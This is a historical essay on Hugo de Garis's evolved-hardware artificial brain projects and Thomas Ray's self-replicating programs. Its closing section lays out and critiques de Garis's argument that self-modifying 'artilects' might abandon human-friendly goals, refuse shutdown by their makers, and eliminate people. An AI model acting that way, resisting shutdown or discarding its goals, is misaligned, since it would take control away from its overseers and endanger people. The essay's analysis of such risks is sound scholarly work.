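# Hugo de Garis, Thomas Ray and the early plans to evolve artificial minds: what they built and how they judged the dangers

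## Evolving intelligence instead of designing it

In the 1990s, two researchers at ATR, a telecommunications research institute near Kyoto, Japan, tried to evolve intelligent machines instead of designing them. Hugo de Garis, an Australian computer scientist, evolved small artificial neural circuits in electronic hardware and planned to join many of them into an artificial brain. Thomas Ray, an American ecologist, wrote programs that copied themselves, mutated and competed for room in a computer's memory, and he wanted to let them evolve across the internet. The two disagreed sharply about the danger. De Garis forecast a war over whether humanity should build machines far more intelligent than itself. Ray thought that people could confine evolving programs to a purpose-built space and breed the useful ones.

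Both projects relied on the idea that evolution might produce intelligence in a computer, as it had in living things. The human brain evolved without a designer, as organisms varied, some left more offspring than others, and the offspring inherited what had worked. The same process in a computer might produce an intelligence that no engineer would know how to design. According to a Stanford course page titled *Tierra*, Ray's view was that evolution is the only process with a proven ability to produce intelligence. In *A Computational Approach to Evolutionary Biology*, a report he wrote at ATR, Ray (1995) predicted that digital minds would be so alien that people would have trouble recognising them.

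The case for evolving intelligence rests on a single success, though, and nature had a whole planet and billions of years to achieve it. In 1927 the Scottish physicist L. L. Whyte had already argued that people would have to evolve higher intelligence rather than design it, and he estimated that a mind at the level of a mammal would take at least a million years (Taylor and Dorin, 2020, *Rise of the Self-Replicators*). His figure does not apply directly to computers, because he was thinking of chemical life and computers can run through generations far faster than animals breed. But in the 1990s nobody knew how far evolution could be scaled down and still produce intelligence.

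Samuel Butler had a similar idea long before Whyte. In June 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, wrote to a Christchurch newspaper that machines were developing much faster than animals or plants and that humanity was creating its own successors. He advised people to destroy all their machines, but suspected that they already depended on them too heavily to do so. Alan Turing, who knew Butler's work, proposed a practical way to apply the idea in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He suggested building a simple "child machine" and educating it, rather than programming an adult mind, and finding a good child machine by trial. The machine's structure would correspond to heredity, changes to it would correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement would replace natural selection. Turing hoped that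 this would be faster than natural evolution, because an experimenter who can trace a weakness can also think of a change that might fix it.

### How a genetic algorithm works

De Garis's main tool was the genetic algorithm, a search method that scores a population of candidate designs, copies the best with random changes, and repeats. John Holland of the University of Michigan gave the method its name. According to *Artificial Evolution*, a chapter of Kevin Kelly's book *Out of Control*, Holland was the first to describe evolution's power to optimise in a mathematical form that programmers could easily use.

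Each candidate is a string of bits (zeros and ones) that encodes a possible solution to a problem. The designer decides beforehand what the bits represent, such as the connections of a neural circuit or, in an example from Ray's *Genetic Algorithms* (1996), the coefficients of an equation. The designer also writes a fitness function, which scores each string to determine which ones the program copies.

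A toy problem shows the steps. The program works with four strings of six bits, and its fitness function counts the ones in each string, so the best possible string is 111111, with a score of 6. The program starts with the random strings 110100, 011011, 100000 and 001010, which score 3, 4, 1 and 2.

In the selection step, the program keeps the two best strings, 110100 and 011011, as parents and deletes the others. (Many versions instead choose parents at random, with better odds for higher scores, so that weak strings still have some chance.) In crossover, the program cuts both parents at the same place and swaps the tails. A cut after the third bit gives 110011 and 011100, and a cut after the second bit gives 111011 and 010100. Finally, mutation flips a few bits at random. For example, it might flip the fifth bit of 011100, giving 011110, and the second bit of 010100, giving 000100.

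| Stage | Strings, with their scores | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 110100 (3), 011011 (4), 100000 (1), 001010 (2) | 2.5 |
| After selection | 110100 (3), 011011 (4) | 3.5 |
| After crossover | 110011 (4), 011100 (3), 111011 (5), 010100 (2) | 3.5 |
| After mutation | 110011 (4), 011110 (4), 111011 (5), 000100 (1) | 3.5 |

Selection alone raised the mean. Crossover left the mean unchanged but spread out the scores, so that one child, 111011, now beats both of its parents. Mutation helped one string and hurt another, but it is still necessary. If the next round pairs 111011 with 110011, both parents have a zero in fourth place, and only mutation can give their child a one there. The new population then goes back to the scoring step, and the loop repeats until some string scores well enough.

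A genetic algorithm is useful where a person can recognise a good solution but cannot write one down. In *Artificial Life*, Christopher Langton explained why such cases are common. Engineers have exact languages for specifying a machine, but trial and error is their only general procedure for finding a machine that will behave as they want. Mathematical results that begin with Turing's halting problem (whether a given program will ever stop) also rule out any general method for predicting a program's behaviour from its description. Langton concluded that the only way to learn what some machines do is to run them. A genetic algorithm runs candidates thousands of times and keeps those that score well.

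### With a written score and without one

Ray objected when his colleagues called this natural selection. A person decides how the strings are scored, so the selection is artificial, like a pigeon breeder's. The strings also don't copy themselves; the surrounding program scores them and then copies them. Ray placed the genetic algorithm at the "total control" end of a spectrum, because its designer fixes the form of the solution, the scoring, the kinds of mutation and crossover, and the method of copying. The following year, in *Genetic Algorithms*, a revised version of the same passage, Ray (1997) added that the approach makes "minimal use of evolution's creative potential".

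Other researchers had already loosened some of these controls. In genetic programming, which John Koza did much to develop, the candidates are small programs with a branching structure, and crossover swaps whole branches, so the form and length of the solution can evolve as well. The programs tend to grow, and Ray (1996) warned in *Genetic Programming* that if the score does not penalise size, the growth can consist of meaningless code that the computer must still evaluate. The designer then has to add something to limit the growth. Danny Hillis loosened a different control when he evolved programs for sorting lists. He still decided how to score both the programs and the test lists, but he let the lists evolve too instead of choosing them himself. He scored each list by the number of programs that failed to sort it. Ray (1996) reports that the search took less computation, produced shorter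 sorting programs and showed no tendency to get stuck on mediocre ones.

Natural selection in software works without a score. Suppose that two self-copying programs share a computer. One needs 100 steps to copy itself and the other needs 50, and every copy gets an equal share of processor time. After 500 steps, the slow program has doubled five times and numbers 32, while the fast one has doubled ten times and numbers 1,024. Once they fill the memory, each new copy has to displace an old one, and the slow program soon dies out. Self-copying in a limited space favours speed without anyone writing a rule for it.

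Ray worked at this end of the spectrum. In *Tierra* (Ray, 1996), a page named after his system, he wrote that the only clear criterion he imposed on his programs was the ability to replicate, as in organic evolution. He argued that a written score can reward only what its author has thought of. Programs that copy themselves become part of one another's surroundings, evolve ways to exploit one another, and so create what he called "implicit fitness functions that we would never think of".

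Software has delivered less than that argument implies, though the argument is plausible. Taylor and Dorin (2020) found no artificial system with anything like living nature's capacity to keep producing novelty. After a first burst of activity, such systems settle into a more or less stable state. An explicit fitness score is narrower, but its author at least knows which problem the search is meant to solve.

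Evolution experiments without a score are nearly as old as the electronic computer. Nils Aall Barricelli began with whole numbers on a strip of graph paper. A number *n* copied itself into the square *n* places away, and when two numbers landed on the same square, a different number replaced them, which served as a mutation. The numbers adapted to their conditions, but Barricelli complained that they would never become anything more complex than numbers. He changed the rule so that a number could copy itself only with the help of another number at a particular spot nearby. In 1953 he ran this version on the computer of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, using a strip of 512 squares. Groups of numbers formed that reproduced together, and some of these groups repaired damage while others lived as parasites.

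### Artificial life and the group at ATR

Barricelli remained little known, and the field that later took up his subject, artificial life, began without him. It builds systems, in software or hardware, that behave like living things. Langton organised its first meeting, *An Interdisciplinary Workshop on the Synthesis and Simulation of Living Systems*, at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico from 21 to 25 September 1987. He was also the main organiser of the next two, in 1990 and 1992, according to Edge's *Christopher G. Langton*. Langton argued that biologists have only one example of life to study, the carbon-based kind on Earth, and cannot tell from it which features of life are essential and which are accidental. Building other examples, he argued, would widen the subject from "life-as-we-know-it" to "life-as-it-could-be".

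Langton also contrasted the field with artificial intelligence as people then practised it. He argued that artificial intelligence researchers did not know how brains produce intelligence and had fallen back on ordinary step-by-step programming, which has no demonstrable relation to how nature does it. Biologists did know many of the mechanisms of life, and Langton wanted to copy those by using many simple parts, each following its own rules, with no central controller. J. Doyne Farmer and Alletta d'A. Belin, whom Taylor and Dorin quote, thought that organisms designed by humans, able to reproduce and evolve, would probably appear within a century.

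Ray went further than most and held that his programs were living things in their own right. He distinguished a simulation, in which data in a computer represent something else, such as a population of mosquitoes, from what he called an instantiation, in which the data represent only themselves. His test for life was self-replication and evolution without a fixed limit, though he conceded that other people were unlikely to agree on it. Whether the programs were alive matters little to the dispute about danger, because a program that copies itself and mutates raises the same practical questions either way.

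By August 1995 Ray was working at ATR's Human Information Processing Research Laboratories in the town of Seika, where de Garis also worked, in the evolutionary systems group. Both believed that evolution could do what engineers could not, but they differed over how much of the process the designer should control. De Garis mostly wrote a scoring rule for each neural circuit he wanted and let a genetic algorithm search for the circuit, while Ray mostly let selection depend on how well the programs copied themselves.

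### The problem of control

A builder who selects on behaviour need not understand what he has built. The score measures only what a candidate does in the tests, and very different candidates can do equally well. Even in the toy problem, 110011 and 011110 get the same mark although they agree in only two of their six places. Two evolved circuits with equal scores may differ just as much inside, and may behave differently on inputs that the tests left out. The "total control" Ray described is control over the search and doesn't include knowing how the winner works. Turing similarly remarked in 1950 that the teacher of a learning machine would often know very little about what went on inside it. An engineer can still study a particular small circuit by taking it apart or trying it on more inputs, because the mathematical limits that Langton described concern general methods. This becomes harder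 with larger systems, such as the brain de Garis wanted to build.

When programs select themselves, they may do nothing useful for their builder. Suppose the slow program in the race above was slow because it spent half of its steps on a calculation that its owner wanted. A mutation that deletes the calculation doubles the speed of copying, and the useless version takes over. Ray accepted this loss of control and even sought it. In *Digital Evolution*, Ray (1996) described the history of his subject as one of "deliberate efforts to reduce our control of the process". The builder still decides how much memory there is, how often mutations happen and how the programs share the processor. He can also try to make success at copying depend on useful work.

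Barricelli tried that in 1959 and 1960, on an IBM 704 computer in New York. When two of his groups of numbers competed for the same square, they now played a simple board game for it, with part of each group's own sequence read as its strategy. Play improved in several runs, but the results varied, and in at least one run a parasite evolved that never developed an efficient strategy of its own. It relied on its host to play against uninfected groups, spread to them through those games, and disrupted the host's further progress.

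Barricelli's numbers could not hurt anyone, and a few runs on a strip of squares are weak evidence about anything larger. Ray thought self-copying programs could be harmful depending on where they ran. He wrote in 1995 that computer viruses and worms can already replicate, "but fortunately" they cannot evolve.

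## Hugo de Garis's project to evolve an artificial brain in hardware

De Garis wanted to run a genetic algorithm fast enough to evolve tens of thousands of neural circuits and join them into one brain. When he began the project at ATR in 1993, he aimed to build a brain of a billion artificial neurons by 2001. An artificial neuron is a simple unit that adds up incoming signals and sends one on if the total is high enough. Most artificial neural networks then had tens to hundreds of neurons. De Garis and Korkin (2001) recalled in *An artificial brain* that the goal "seemed ludicrous" at the time.

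The idea grew out of his doctoral work in Brussels, where he evolved a neural network that made a pair of stick legs walk on a screen. He then built a simulated four-legged animal, Lizzy, which could walk, turn, peck at food and mate, with a separately evolved network for each behaviour. Other networks detected prey, mates and predators and switched the behaviours on and off. De Garis (1996), in *"CAM-Brain" ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*, wrote that virtually every network he tried to evolve had evolved successfully. But each new network slowed the simulation on his Macintosh, and more than about a dozen made it impractical.

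In the summer of 1992, while visiting a colleague at George Mason University in Virginia, de Garis heard about FPGAs (field-programmable gate arrays), chips whose circuits a user can rewire by loading new data. The data are a string of bits, the same form that candidates take in a genetic algorithm. De Garis saw that he could evolve the circuit at the speed of electronics by evolving the string. He called hardware that evolves its own structure a "Darwin machine".

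His first design at ATR still ran as software. It used a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that update by fixed rules based on the states of their neighbours. Networks grew across the grid as trails three cells wide, and the genetic algorithm evolved the sequence of signals that made a trail extend, turn or split. De Garis wrote the rules himself, and in the summer of 1994 he finished a two-dimensional version with 11,000 of them. It evolved circuits that produced a sine wave, and a simple artificial retina that measured the speed and direction of a moving line. The three-dimensional version took more than 60,000 rules, far too many to build into a chip, so the group needed a much simpler model.

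### How a module grows and signals

The simpler model is called CoDi, for "collect and distribute". *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains* (De Garis, Korkin and Shimohara, 2000) describes it as it stood in December 1998. Each module, an evolved neural circuit with one task, occupies a cube of 24 × 24 × 24 cells, or 13,824 in all. Opposite faces of the cube are connected, so a branch that grows out of the top comes back in at the bottom. The designers allowed at most one neuron in each block of 2 × 2 × 3 cells, so a module can hold up to 1,152 neurons.

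Growth begins with neurons in some of these places and all the remaining cells blank. Each cell holds six bits of the module's chromosome, the string that the genetic algorithm evolves. A neuron sends two kinds of growth signal into the blank cells around it. One turns a blank cell into part of a dendrite, a branch that carries signals to the neuron. The other turns it into part of an axon, a branch that carries signals away. The new cell then passes the growth signal on, and its six bits determine whether the signal goes straight ahead, to the left, three ways at once, or nowhere. The branches spread for several hundred clock ticks, until they fill the space.

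The growth instructions take up 82,944 of the chromosome's 91,008 bits. The other 8,064 provide exactly seven bits for each possible neuron, which fits de Garis and Korkin's description: one bit sets whether the neuron exists, and one bit for each of its six faces sets whether signals through that face count for or against firing.

Once growth stops, the cells switch to carrying neural signals. A signal is a single bit, so at each tick a cell passes on either a pulse or nothing. Pulses travel out along an axon, cross wherever it touches another neuron's dendrite, and move down the dendrite to that neuron. The neuron keeps a running count, adding one for each excitatory pulse and subtracting one for each inhibitory pulse. In the later version of the model, the count usually has to exceed 2 for the neuron to fire. If two excitatory pulses arrive at the first tick, the count is 2 and the neuron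 does not fire. If two more arrive at the next tick along with one inhibitory pulse, the count reaches 3, and the neuron fires and resets to zero.

Genobyte, a company that Michael Korkin founded in Boulder, Colorado, built this model into a computer called the CAM-Brain Machine (CAM stands for "cellular automata machine"). It had 72 FPGAs, each of which held 192 cells, so together they held exactly one module. De Garis chose a chip from Xilinx's XC6200 series partly because a genetic algorithm loads a great deal of random data, which could not damage that chip. Engineers designed the circuit for a cell, and the chromosome only selected what each cell would do, so evolution did not rewire the chips freely.

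### Turning pulses into a score

To score a module, the machine has to compare the module's stream of pulses with what the engineer wanted. Counting the pulses over a stretch of time would work, but it is slow, and the delays add up in a brain where signals pass through 20 or more modules in a row. De Garis and colleagues worried that a robot might react to a waving finger many seconds late, so they wanted a number at every tick.

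They solved this by having each pulse add a short, fixed curve to the output. In their example, the curve is 1, 4, 9, 5, −2 and the pulse train is 1101001, which has pulses at ticks 0, 1, 3 and 6. Each pulse starts its own copy of the curve, and the output at any tick is the sum of the copies' values at that tick.

| Tick | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
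| Pulse at 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 5 | −2 | | | | | | |
| Pulse at 1 | | 1 | 4 | 9 | 5 | −2 | | | | | |
| Pulse at 3 | | | | 1 | 4 | 9 | 5 | −2 | | | |
| Pulse at 6 | | | | | | | 1 | 4 | 9 | 5 | −2 |
| Output | 1 | 5 | 13 | 15 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 9 | 5 | −2 |

Mathematicians call this operation convolution. The machine then adds up the absolute differences between the output and the target curve at each tick. If the engineer had wanted 12 at tick 2 and 8 at tick 4, and the module matched the target everywhere else, the total error would be 2. A smaller error means a better score. A second procedure turns a curve into pulses, so an engineer could specify both inputs and outputs as curves. When the group converted a test curve into pulses and back again, the result was off by only about 2 per cent.

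### How fast and how large

Evolving one module took a population of 30 to 100 circuits and 200 to 600 generations, so the genetic algorithm might grow and test as many as 60,000 circuits. Each test ran for up to 1,000 ticks, and every cell updated at every tick:

60,000 × 1,000 × 13,824 ≈ 829 billion cell updates.

The CAM-8, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology machine that the group had used before, updated 200 million cells a second and took 69 minutes to evolve one module. At that rate, the 10,000 modules of what de Garis and colleagues called a simple "insect-like" brain would have taken about 500 days. They expected the CAM-Brain Machine to update 150 billion cells a second and to evolve a module "in about a second". By their own figures, the longest runs would take about 5.5 seconds, but the claim is fair for shorter runs. A run of 30 circuits over 200 generations needs only about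 83 billion updates, which would take just over half a second.

The finished machine came fairly close. De Garis, Buller and colleagues (2001), in *Initial evolvability experiments on the CAM-brain machines (CBMs)*, report that evolving 100 circuits over 100 generations took "a few seconds". The cell updates alone should have taken about one second at the machine's final speed of 130 billion updates a second. An ordinary computer attached to the machine chose the parents for each generation, which may account for some of the difference. Even so, the machine was well over a hundred times faster than the CAM-8.

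The 1998 design had room for 32,768 modules of 1,152 neurons each, or 37.7 million neurons. De Garis and colleagues insisted that the original goal of a billion was "still reachable if we really want". *CoDi Technique* (Buller, Chodakowski and colleagues, 1999) reports that by November 1999 the design had grown to 64,640 modules and 74.5 million neurons. That is about 7 per cent of the goal, and it measures the memory set aside for modules that people had yet to evolve. *Guinness World Records* nevertheless listed the machine in its 2001 edition as the "World's Most Complex Artificial Brain", according to the press profile *Genobyte's Brain thinks for itself*.

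A full brain would also have been slow. Since the chips held only one module at a time, the machine had to load a module, run it for 96 ticks, save its output pulses and load the next. De Garis and colleagues estimated that controlling a robot takes 50 to 100 ticks per module, 10 to 20 times a second, or at least 500 ticks per module each second. The finished machine could run more than 900 with 10,000 modules, but fewer than 150 with all 64,640.

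### What the modules could do

Most of the published results come from software simulations of the CoDi model, which the group ran while waiting for the machine. De Garis and colleagues describe six modules of increasing difficulty.

| Module | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | Send pulses when exactly one of two inputs is on | 240 of 256 points after about 20 generations |
| Timer | Stay silent for 30 ticks, send pulses for 20, stay silent for 20 | Perfect score after about 150 generations |
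| Double timer | Send two bursts of pulses at set times | 95.7 per cent after about 100 generations |
| Switchable module | Send many pulses with a switch off and few with it on | 42 more pulses with the switch off, over 90 ticks |
| Wave detector | Respond to one repeating pattern and not to another | 48 more pulses for the right pattern, over 90 ticks |
| Line-motion detector | Respond to a line moving down a 12 × 12 grid and not to random dots | 35 more pulses for the line |

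The exclusive-or module could not have scored 256, because signals need several ticks to cross the cube. It was a basic test of the approach, and the group wrote that failing it would have cast doubt on the whole project. The timers evolved quickly, considering that the search was through strings of around 90,000 bits. De Garis and colleagues guessed that so many different circuits can do these jobs that a search soon finds one.

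The group was proudest of the line-motion detector, which it compared to the cells that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found in the visual region of a cat's brain. Those cells respond to lines at a particular angle and speed. The evolved module had a much easier test, since it only had to tell the moving line from random noise. A circuit that responded to any regular pattern, including a line moving up or sideways, could have scored just as well. Nobody could settle the question by examining the circuit, either. "Of course, we have no idea how the circuit does what it does," the group wrote, and it said the method traded scientific understanding for engineering performance. It expected hardly anyone to care how one module among millions worked.

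Buller and colleagues tested one module more carefully. They evolved a memory unit that was supposed to start firing after four pulses in a row on one input and stop after four in a row on another. It passed all 32 tests that they had held back from its evolution. They then found that three pulses also worked, and that two very nearly did. They called this property interesting, and it may do no harm in a memory unit, but the 32 tests had not revealed that the circuit behaved differently from what they had specified.

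The modules had clear limits too. When de Garis and Korkin evolved one to follow an arbitrary curve, it stayed close to the curve for a while and then drifted away. They concluded that a module has only so much "evolvable capacity" and proposed dividing long movements into slices of time, with a separate module for each. De Garis suspected that the one-bit signals partly caused the problem. The networks he had evolved for his doctorate used signals of 8 to 10 bits and had evolved remarkably well, though they also had limits. The group had cut the signals to one bit to fit the model onto the chips, which may have increased speed but limited what they could evolve.

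In 2001 the group published results from its first experiments on the machine itself, in the paper on initial evolvability and in *Early experiments on the CAM-Brain Machine (CBM)* (De Garis, De Penning and colleagues, 2001). The group was still checking whether single modules evolved well enough, which it considered essential before anyone tried to build a brain from them.

Kyung-Joong Kim and Sung-Bae Cho of Yonsei University in Seoul, who were not part of de Garis's group, evolved modules of the same type for robot control. In *Robot Action Selection for Higher Behaviors with CAM-Brain Modules* (2001), they worked with one module for avoiding obstacles and another for following a light. In *A unified architecture for agent behaviors with selection of evolved neural network* (2006), they called evolution a useful way to find the structure of such networks but saw difficulties in relying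 on it directly for harder problems. They instead evolved simple behaviours and added a separate mechanism to select among them. Their work supports de Garis's belief that small modules can evolve, but suggests that larger abilities would need a good deal of human design.

### What people had to design

De Garis planned for people to design much of the brain. In 1996 he still hoped that evolution might find the connections between modules as well as the modules themselves. But with the machine that Genobyte built, people he called "evolutionary engineers" would write the fitness function for every module, and "brain architects" would decide which modules the brain needed and connect them by hand.

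Writing a fitness function took some skill. For the double timer, the group gave more points for correct ticks near the start, so that the search would get the beginning right before the end. Each correct tick earned 12 points in the first silent stretch, 7 in the first burst, and 3, 2 and 1 in the stretches after that. For the switchable module, the engineers gave a large reward for any difference in the right direction, a hundredth of that for a difference in the wrong direction, and a tiny bonus for producing pulses at all. Without the bonus, a silent circuit would have scored no worse than one that fired equally in both cases, leaving the search less to build on.

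De Garis and colleagues allowed half an hour of thought per module. At that rate, a brain of 32,000 modules would need four engineers for two years, and one of a million modules would need about 120 engineers for the same time. They assumed that each module would evolve more or less as specified, although they warned that not all do. In a 1997 text that survives in a mailing-list message, *the latest on de Garis's CAM brains*, de Garis hoped that Japan would multiply the size of its artificial brains by ten every two years and employ 2,000 evolutionary engineers on a brain of ten million modules by 2005.

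De Garis and colleagues expected the architecture to be their biggest challenge, and more engineers would not have solved it. Evolution had seemed attractive because nobody knew how to design a mind. But the project evolved only parts small enough for a person to specify, and no fitness function scored the brain as a whole. People still had to work out which tens of thousands of parts would produce intelligent behaviour, and how to connect them.

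The modules would also stop evolving once they were in the brain. At first de Garis did not expect them to learn either, because tens of thousands of fixed modules already seemed complicated enough. By 1998 he thought pulses circulating inside a module might serve as a memory. He had not yet evolved such a module, but he sketched a test for one, modelled on Pavlov's dogs, with one input for meat and another for a bell. The module should at first respond to the meat and ignore the bell. After receiving both together, it should respond to the bell even without the meat.

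### Robokoneko

The brain was meant to control a robot kitten called Robokoneko, Japanese for "robot child cat". De Garis and colleagues said they chose a life-sized kitten because it would attract the media, people wouldn't need a doctorate to see what it could do, and the publicity would make it easier to get money after the project ended in 2001. The design was about 25 centimetres long and had 23 motors, 14 of them in the legs, as well as a camera, microphones and touch sensors. The brain was too big to fit inside, so it would control the kitten by radio.

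Evolving the kitten's movements on a real robot would have been too slow, since a genetic algorithm needs thousands of trials. The group decided to evolve them in Working Model 3D, a commercial program that simulates moving bodies, and then use the resulting motor signals as target curves for modules in the CAM-Brain Machine. De Garis and colleagues called this a "necessary evil" because it brought back the slow software evolution that the machine was supposed to replace. They expected movement to need only a small share of the modules and most of the others to handle perception and decisions.

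The profile of Genobyte describes Korkin demonstrating a simulated kitten that walked, jumped and pranced across his laptop screen after several thousand generations of evolution. The profile attributes this behaviour to the machine's neural network, but Korkin explains in it that the chromosome was the sequence of motor actions. If so, evolution acted directly on the movements, which was only the first stage of the plan. In that case, the demonstration is no evidence that evolved modules could control a body, let alone that a brain made of them could decide what the body should do.

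De Garis and Korkin predicted that the physical robot kitten would be running around the laboratory in about two years, but they never built its brain.

### What happened to the machines

The first CAM-Brain Machine reached ATR in May 1999, and research on it began that December. Two months later de Garis left for Starlab, a private research laboratory in Brussels, which bought a machine of its own for half a million dollars. ATR closed the laboratory where he had worked on 28 February 2001, and Starlab went bankrupt a few months later.

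In 2002 de Garis wrote an account of the collapse, which the science fiction writer Damien Broderick reproduced at length in a mailing-list post, *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis* (Broderick, 2002). Starlab's machine arrived in the summer of 2000 at an old building with poor air-conditioning, where switching it on often cut off the power. It worked well in a newer building, de Garis wrote, but by then Starlab's chief executive seemed to think it was a dud and had not paid for it in full. The colleague who had designed the machine switched it off over the internet. De Garis had put $100,000 of his own money into Starlab and did not want to press its chief executive. He hoped a loan would settle the debt, but Starlab went bankrupt first.

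This is one side of a bitter quarrel, and the other two men might tell it differently. But de Garis had little reason to play down his technical results, and he wrote that he saw the machine running for only about a month. It did evolve modules in a few seconds, which he found "breath taking". He counted four machines: one in Japan, two in Europe and his former colleague's in the United States. He supposed that the ones in Japan and Europe were sitting unused.

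With nobody developing the machines further, de Garis had to start again. He had moved to Utah State University in 2001, where he and his assistants learned to program the chips themselves so that no colleague could stop their work again. He also turned to quantum computing, and by 2002 he was claiming, too optimistically, that a quantum computer could score every possible chromosome at once and so make evolutionary search unnecessary. A quantum computer can process many possibilities together, but a measurement returns only one result. If the search has no helpful structure, even the best possible quantum method only reduces the number of steps to about its square root. For a chromosome of 91,008 bits, that is still far too many steps for any computer.

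### The China-Brain project

De Garis left Utah in 2006 and then worked at two Chinese universities, Wuhan and Xiamen. In 2008 he received a four-year grant of 3 million yuan (about $436,000) to build China's first artificial brain. His plan resembled his earlier ones. He would evolve about 15,000 neural modules one at a time on an FPGA board, and human architects would join them to control a robot's hundreds of behaviours. The equipment was much cheaper than before, with the board, a small robot and a personal computer together costing about $3,000.

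The project soon grew. *The China-Brain Project*, a report by de Garis, Zhou and colleagues on its first six months, describes a budget of 10.5 million yuan, a team of about 20 people at Xiamen, and a target of 10,000 to 50,000 modules. The team had replaced the CoDi model with one that could take in photographs. An image of 60 × 60 pixels with three colour values per pixel needs 10,800 input neurons, and connecting every neuron to every other would take more than 100 million connections. The new model therefore connected each neuron to only some of the others, and evolution could add or cut connections and change their strengths.

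The first task was to recognise faces. The team photographed six people from five angles each, then evolved a module to respond to three pictures of one person and reject three pictures of each of two others. The module also responded correctly to the other two pictures of the first person. In a later test, a shoe detector rejected faces about 95 per cent of the time. These results are better evidence than those of the line-motion detector, because the team tested the modules on images it had not used to evolve them. But six people is a very small sample, and telling a shoe from a face is much easier than recognising a shoe in a cluttered room.

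Evolution had a smaller part in this brain than in the one de Garis had planned in Japan. The robot was now a NAO, a two-legged machine with 25 motors made by the French company Aldebaran. It came with software for programming movements, which the team decided to use instead of evolving motion control. In October 2008 the team had not yet written the program that would connect the modules, nor had it built its first "micro-brain", which was to have about a dozen modules.

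According to *The China Brain Project* (de Garis, Goertzel and Xiaoxi, 2010), the team had by 2010 moved the evolution of modules to a "Tesla" PC supercomputer, and human architects were still to connect the evolved modules. That year de Garis also published a book about his method, *Artificial Brains*. The publisher's description says he "is building" the Chinese brain, which is expected to have tens of thousands of modules. He retired in late 2010, a year before the project was due to end.

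## De Garis's view: evolved minds cannot be controlled and will divide humanity

De Garis warned about artificial brains before he tried to build one. In *What If AI Succeeds?* (1989), he predicted that within a human generation computers would have as many artificial neurons as a brain has neurons, and that within two generations researchers would know how to use them in a brainlike way. He expected the main political question of the twenty-first century to be whether people or machines would be the dominant species, and he called for a world conference on the subject.

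In a second paper, *The 21st. Century Artilect*, written in May 1989, de Garis (1990) explained why he thought people would lose control. He used the word "artilect", from "artificial intellect", for a machine that can think, especially one far more intelligent than people. He compared his colleagues to the nuclear physicists of the 1930s, few of whom thought hard about nuclear war when they learned that uranium atoms could split. A bomb at least has the advantage of being "totally stupid", he wrote, so people control it, but an artilect would have a mind of its own.

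### The argument from self-modification

The argument has six steps.

1. **The machine experiments on itself.** A sufficiently intelligent machine tries out changes to its own structure and keeps those that work. De Garis called this "Darwinian" experimentation. Each improvement makes the next redesign better and faster, and electronic signals travel about a million times faster than nerve signals, so the machine might soon be beyond human comprehension.
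2. **Nothing stands above its highest goals.** Every machine has some top-level structures, which de Garis called "givens", that determine how it works. The machine can judge any lower change by these. If it changes the givens themselves, it has no higher standard to tell it whether the change is an improvement.
3. **Survival may become the standard.** In living things, a change counts as good if it helps the organism survive. De Garis thought it "just possible" that artilects would have no alternative.
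4. **People cannot foresee the effects.** The changes are partly random, and understanding what they do to the machine's mind would take a greater intellect than people have.
5. **The machine's "moral circuits" may change.** It may lose whatever sympathy it had for people. If materials then ran short, it might decide to remove the "hungriest" of the inferior species.
6. **Rules do not bind it.** Isaac Asimov's fictional robots obey three built-in laws: not to harm people, to follow their orders, and to protect themselves, in that order of priority. De Garis thought such laws unsuitable for a machine that makes random changes to itself, because its attitudes might not stay as people had set them.

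De Garis concluded that people "could never be sure" that artilects would remain friendly. This is a much weaker claim than that they would probably turn hostile. Most of the steps in his argument contain a "may" or a "might", and he gave no estimate of how likely any of them was.

The second step is the most doubtful. A machine considering a change to its highest goal has no higher goal to judge the change by, but it can still use its present one. Suppose its highest goal is to keep a city's water clean, and it considers replacing this with keeping the water cold. Judged by how clean the water would be, the change is a bad one, so the machine has a reason to reject it. A machine that cared about people would likewise have a reason to avoid becoming one that did not.

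De Garis could answer that random changes might alter the goal by accident. He held that people could not understand an artilect's changes to itself because the artilect would be cleverer than they are. An artilect trying to predict a still cleverer successor would have the same difficulty, and might lose its goals even though it wanted to keep them. This reply is reasonable, but it assumes that a machine clever enough to redesign its own mind could not check what the redesign did to its goals, which becomes less plausible the better the machine understands the redesign.

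The third step needs some variants to disappear, since survival cannot favour one variant over another if all of them last forever. De Garis saw that an artilect might be immortal, and that the product of a failed experiment might refuse to let its parents switch it off. He considered three outcomes. The artilects might limit their experiments and so stagnate. Newer versions might replace older ones, which would amount to reproduction and death. Or the growing population might leave Earth in search of resources. Only the second outcome clearly subjects every change to a test of survival. Even then, the surroundings determine which versions survive. If people chose which versions to keep, those that pleased people would do best, though a machine can please people without caring about them.

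### Obedient machines

De Garis thought it naive to believe that people could build artilects that would obey them. He defended this partly by definition, writing that obedient machines "are not artilects according to my conception of the word". He accepted that people would build machines that showed real intelligence and remained "totally obedient", but said he worried about the other kind. If artilects are uncontrollable by definition, the claim that people cannot control them needs no evidence.

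Without the definition, the remaining claim is that if someone builds a machine that freely changes its own goals by trial and error, in ways people cannot follow, nobody can guarantee how it will treat them. This is hard to dispute, but it leaves open whether anyone would build such a machine when an obedient one was available, and whether an obedient machine could start changing its goals in this way without anybody intending it.

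De Garis thought competition would keep people developing artilects. In 1990 he expected military powers to continue for fear that the other side would build smarter "soldier robots". In his book manuscript *The Artilect War* (2001), he gave the rivalry between the United States and China as the likely case. He also expected commercial pressure, as people would replace their household robots with cleverer models every few years.

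These pressures explain why machines would become more intelligent, but not why anyone would want them to be disobedient. Armies have strong reasons to want soldier robots that follow orders, and households would have little reason to pay extra for a cleaning robot that chose its own goals. De Garis therefore needed another premise, such as that high intelligence requires free self-modification, or that people couldn't tell whether a very intelligent machine was still obedient. In 1990 he made the first part of his definition of "artilect". He came closer to the second later, when he wrote about how engineers would build artilects.

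By 2001 he had also redefined an artilect as a "godlike massively intelligent machine", which does not rule out obedience, so his argument rested more on the gap in intelligence. He argued that people swat a mosquito without a thought, even though it has billions of cells and is more complex than anything twentieth-century scientists could build, and that artilects might regard people in the same way. He answered the objection that artilects would respect humanity as their parent by saying that nobody could be certain of it.

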